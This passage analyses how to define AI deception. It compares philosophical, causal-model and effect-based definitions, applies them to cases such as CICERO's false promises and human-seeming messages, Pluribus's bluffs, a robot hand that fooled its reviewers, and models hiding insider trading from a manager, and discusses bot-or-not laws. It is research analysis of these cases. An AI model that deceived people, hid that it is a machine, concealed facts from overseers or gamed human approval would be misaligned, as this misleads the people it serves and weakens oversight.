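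In their survey of the field, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) also try to define deception without referring to intention. They call a signal deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's, acts reasonably on it, and by doing so benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition still requires the sender to have a belief. Nothing in CICERO's input indicated that it was a program, so it is hard to say what it would believe about having a girlfriend.

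### Intention, lying and silence

Many philosophers use stricter definitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional view is that deceiving someone means intentionally giving them a false belief that one knows or believes to be false, and that lying means telling another person something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it.

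A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but deception has to succeed. People can also deceive without making a statement, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives feints in sport as an example. A decoy in StarCraft or a bet in poker might therefore deceive an opponent, but neither can be a lie because neither is a statement.

Philosophers use "bald-faced lie" more narrowly than Park and colleagues do, for a falsehood that everyone involved recognises, such as a guilty student's denial to a dean who already knows the truth. The girlfriend message could have helped CICERO only if the player did not recognise it as false.

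Silence is harder to classify. On the traditional view, nobody can lie by saying nothing, but Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that people can deceive that way. They distinguished eight forms of deception, in which the deceiver either causes or merely allows someone to acquire a false belief, keep a false belief, lose a true belief or miss the chance to gain a true belief. They also thought deception could be unintentional, but later philosophers, including Thomas Carson, Jennifer Saul and Paul Faulkner, require an intention.

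Critics of the wider view reply that keeping people ignorant is different from deceiving them. That is a weak defence of Meta's silence, because CICERO's opponents probably believed, falsely, that a person was playing, and Meta let them go on believing it. Meta also did more than stay silent, since it had entered the program in a league of people under an ordinary account.

Papaya went further by removing posts about bots from its Facebook group, which made it harder for customers to learn the truth, and by falsely telling them "we do not use bots".

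The traditional definition of lying also requires the liar to believe that the listener is a person. In the Maryland study, players labelled some of their messages to CICERO as lies, but this definition would exclude any they sent knowing that CICERO was a machine. Some philosophers reject the requirement that the liar believe the listener is a person.

### A definition for causal models

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition that keeps belief and intention but infers both from how an agent would behave in different circumstances. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it for games drawn as causal diagrams, in which arrows show what each player can observe and what affects each player's score. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

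- S intentionally causes T's decision, written Dᵀ
- T believes φ, and φ is false
- S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ was false. To test for intention, one compares the agent's policy π, its rule for choosing actions, with an alternative π′. The agent intends an outcome o if the prospect of o is what makes π better than π′. In symbols, with U for the agent's expected score,

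U(π) > U(π′), but U(π′ with o guaranteed) ≥ U(π).

In their example, S has an army that is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S can defend or retreat, and T sees S's choice before deciding whether to attack. S gains 2 points if T does not attack, plus 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T gains 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone.

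In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. T is right nine times out of ten. A weak S scores 2 by defending but would score 1 by retreating, because T would attack.

Suppose S is weak. T holds back, as it would if it had seen that S was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that S was weak. By this test, T falsely believes that S is strong. S also intends T to hold back, because if T were certain not to attack, a weak S would rather retreat and score 3. Finally, S does not believe that it is strong. S defends whatever its strength, so by the test it has no belief about its strength, and the definition requires only that S lack the belief that T holds.

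This makes the definition easy to apply to programs, but the conditions do not require S to have caused T's false belief. Taken literally, they could cover an honest proposal from CICERO to an opponent who would have refused the same proposal from a machine. CICERO aims to get the opponent to agree, the opponent wrongly believes that CICERO is human, and CICERO has no such belief. Sahbane and colleagues also describe deceiving as intentionally causing a false belief, so they presumably do not mean the conditions this broadly. For the verdicts below, a case counts as deception only if the deceiver helped to create or maintain the false belief.

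### From misleading output to deceptive mechanism

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, classifies the mistakes researchers can make when they infer a deceptive mechanism from what a model writes. He imagines a system that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. This looks like deceit, even though the second flip did not depend on the trade or on anyone's beliefs.

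Shkolnikov describes four errors and tests them on two openly available models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One error, *deferred commitment*, is treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice or reason. He told the models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked what they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten, because they had never made a choice. When he wrote a secret choice into the conversation, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. This is a good reason to distrust CICERO's explanation to Russia, given after it attacked, that it had done so because it expected a betrayal. That explanation may have had nothing to do with the attack's cause.

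*Selection misattribution* means assuming that a model preferred what it wrote. Language models often choose words partly at random, so a model can write a false answer even though it gave the true one a higher probability. CICERO also picked at random from the messages that passed its filters, so the remark about the girlfriend may have been one of several acceptable replies.

*Utility misattribution* means assuming that a model prefers a falsehood because it gains something by misleading someone. The last error Shkolnikov describes, *emergence misattribution*, is crediting the model with a strategy that came from its instructions or training. A model playing an impostor in Among Us may invent its own alibi, but the prompt gave it a role that requires one. In one version of a simulated trading task, Shkolnikov gave models a reason to conceal inside information. In another, he also told them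 how to do it. Adding the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The reason alone did not have the same effect as the reason and tactic together, but he does not claim that models can never work out a tactic themselves.

### Six cases under three definitions

The table applies each definition to whoever might have done the deceiving, whether a program or the people behind it. "Not shown" means the evidence does not settle the matter.

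| Case | Park and colleagues | Traditional definition | Causal-model definition | Possible deceiver | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girlfriend message | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | CICERO for the message, Meta for the non-disclosure | Whether CICERO chose the reply for its effect on the player |
| North Sea promise | Yes | Not shown | Yes, if CICERO planned to attack and chose the promise for its effect on England | CICERO | CICERO's planned orders when it wrote to England |
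| Poker bluff | Yes | Not shown for Pluribus | Yes, if opponents fold too often | Pluribus | Whether the bluff pays because opponents fold |
| Feigned interest in worthless items | Yes | Not shown | Yes for the planning bot, if the partner was misled | The bargaining bot | Whether the demand changed what the partner thought the bot wanted |
| Bot labelled as a person | Yes, by the researchers | Yes, by the researchers | Doubtful | The researchers | Who supplied the label |
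| Cash-game bots | Yes, by the company | Yes, by the company | Yes, by the company | Papaya | What Papaya knew when it denied using bots |

The girlfriend message alone doesn't clearly meet Park and colleagues' definition of deception, which requires a systematic pattern. The best evidence of a pattern is that Meta's team had noticed the model inventing details about its personal life and built a filter against it.

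The causal-model definition is easier to meet than the traditional one in the case of the North Sea promise, because it does not require CICERO to have had any idea of what England believed. If the value filter favoured this promise because England would then leave the sea undefended, CICERO intended England's decision in the sense the definition requires. But Park and colleagues' evidence does not show whether the filter was active here.

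A human poker player who bluffs to make others think they are beaten meets the traditional definition, but Pluribus may not, because it may only have been maximising its winnings. The causal-model definition also gives a strange result for the worked poker hand. In equilibrium, a player with a losing card earns the same by bluffing as by checking, so bluffing has no advantage that the opponent's fold could explain. Read strictly, the definition of intention is met only against opponents who fold more often than they should.

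The planning version of the bargaining bot simulated its partner's replies, so it could make a demand because it predicted a concession. To test whether the version that had only learned from rewards made such demands to win concessions, researchers could repeat its training with partners who ignored them. If the bot still learned to make the demands, winning concessions was not the reason.

In the case of the mislabelled bot, it is most important to identify who did the deceiving. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* cites the prisoner's dilemma experiment as a case of robots that do not disclose their true nature, and discusses it as a possible benefit of robot deception. But *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) notes that, under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that it cannot influence. S++ had no influence over its label.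 The researchers knew which labels were false and wanted players to believe them. It is doubtful whether this counts as deception under the causal-model definition, but only because the researchers wanted to measure the players' decisions, not to bring about a particular one.

Papaya's executives disguised bots that were little more than scores with usernames. This is the clearest case of intentional deception in the table, but it doesn't show whether machines deceive.

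### Accidents and ordinary play

A definition of deception based on effects can cover innocent mistakes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks of C. S. Lewis. She has caused a false belief without meaning to, which is deception on Chisholm and Feehan's account.

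Park and colleagues would exclude Steffi's remark because it is not part of a pattern. They contrast it, in effect, with a simulated robot hand that researchers trained to grasp a ball by rewarding what human reviewers approved. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it appeared to be holding the ball. The program did not know anyone was watching, but it created this false impression because reviewers had approved it.

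Requiring a pattern excludes isolated accidents but not systematic errors. A model that keeps repeating a popular misconception gives people false beliefs, and Park and colleagues count this as deception. Shkolnikov points out that such a model may produce the false sentence because it assigns that sentence a higher probability, not because the sentence misleads. He accepts that their definition is useful for classifying risks but thinks it is too coarse to explain why a system behaved as it did.

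A player who loses an army after a false promise is no better off if the promise came from imitation. But the cause matters for predicting what the program will do next. Better training data might remove CICERO's personal excuses if they came from imitation, but if it chose them because they worked, it might find another excuse.

### Whether anyone can check an intention

The opposite complaint is that nobody can look inside a neural network and find an intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out of its definition for this reason, and compares the problem to one that animal researchers face. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) borrows a scale from animal research that runs from passive deception, such as camouflage, through conditioned deception to complex or tactical deception. A bargaining bot that learned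 through rewards to ask for worthless items fits the conditioned level. Placing it higher would require evidence that it worked out how the request would mislead its partner.

Park and colleagues reply that belief and intention may not be so mysterious. Many philosophers are functionalists, who define a mental state by the role it plays in a system rather than by what the system is made of. If attributing a goal to a program is the best way to predict its behavior, that is some evidence that it has the goal. Park and colleagues add that their definition does not depend on this. Even a model that is only playing a role can learn to play deceptive roles.

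Experiments can test parts of an intention, which helps with particular cases that philosophy alone will not settle. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first tests a model with factual questions, without pressure to lie, and checks that its answers are consistent. It treats these answers as the model's belief and compares them with what the model says under pressure. This helps separate lies from ignorance, but it tests belief rather than intent. It also risks Shkolnikov's first error, because an answer to one prompt does not prove what the model would have favoured when it answered another.

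A more direct test varies what the listener knows. In Shkolnikov's trading task, the model trades on a tip about a merger and must then tell a manager whether it had non-public information before the announcement. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen. Concealment can mislead only a manager who doesn't know, so this is evidence that the possibility of misleading someone affected the models' answers.

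The effect depended heavily on how he worded the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, but only 8 and 1 with negative wording. The test also doesn't show where the tendency came from, since a model could have learned it from text about people with something to hide. Still, this kind of evidence is missing for the girlfriend message.

In very small games, a program can apply the causal-model definition by checking every possible situation. Sahbane and colleagues used such a check during training to reject deceptive policies, and their agent learned the best honest policy in both games they tried. They warn that this may become impractical in larger games. StarCraft clearly has too many possible positions to check.

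### Permitted bluffs and unpermitted identities

Most philosophers treat the definition of lying and its wrongness as separate questions. A poker player who bluffs does nothing wrong, because the game allows it, but the bluff can still deceive.

Some definitions of lying take the listener's permission into account. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius held that a lie violates the listener's right to judge freely, so nobody can lie to a person who has agreed to hear untruths. Carson reaches a similar conclusion about bargaining. If two hardened negotiators both know that the other routinely misstates their limits, neither guarantees the truth of "that is the highest I can go", so on his account saying it falsely is not a lie.

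Experienced Diplomacy players are in much the same position, because they know the rules let them say anything. The people who bargained with Facebook's bot are a less certain case, since nothing suggests they had agreed to give no weight to each other's statements about hats and books.

Park and colleagues raise a different concern, that deception permitted in a game may spread beyond the game. They argue that programs such as CICERO and AlphaStar should not escape regulation just because they only play games, since the research behind them can contribute to deceptive products elsewhere. They suggest that an ethics board could have asked whether Meta should have studied cooperation in a collaborative game instead of Diplomacy. Their concern is a reason for oversight, but the cases do not show how much of a program's skill at bluffing would carry over to other uses.

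Permission to mislead an opponent about play also does not automatically include permission to mislead them about one's identity. According to Grotius, consent removes the right to the truth only about the matters it covers. Accepting false promises in Diplomacy therefore does not mean accepting a hidden machine opponent. The StarCraft players who opted in to AlphaStar's trial, however, had accepted one.

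Grotius held that one may presume a listener's tacit consent to a falsehood that benefits them, such as an untruth that comforts a sick friend. A defender of concealment could argue that this also covers hidden bots that give beginners a chance to win. But critics think such exceptions excuse too much, and a company that presumes its customers' consent has a financial interest in doing so.

### The proposal for "bot-or-not" laws

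Park and colleagues want "bot-or-not" laws that would take this decision away from the operator by requiring AI systems and their outputs to be clearly distinguishable from human employees and human work. Companies would have to disclose when customer-service users are talking to a chatbot, and the chatbot would have to introduce itself as an AI. Images and videos made by AI would carry a visible sign, such as a thick red border. They say the laws could prevent cases such as one in which a mental-health provider used GPT-3 to offer counselling without clearly telling users.

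The proposal does not mention games, and its specific rules would miss most of the cases in the table. For example, CICERO was not serving customers, and Papaya's bots did not talk; the company's false denials came from customer-service staff. A version for games would have to cover accounts as well as conversations, as California's law arguably does, but omit that law's requirement that the bot be used to influence a sale or a vote.

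Lawmakers would also have to decide whether such a law requires a label on every machine player or only a general notice. A label on each account would have made AlphaStar's blind trial impossible, but a notice like Blizzard's would have allowed it. Labels can also reduce cooperation, as they did for S++, even when the machine is a good partner. A researcher who wants an exemption on those grounds could still ask players for consent in advance.

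Because dishonest operators can remove labels, Park and colleagues also suggest ways to verify that content came from a person, such as digital signatures. If player accounts used these signatures, players would have to prove they are human, instead of operators having to label their machines.
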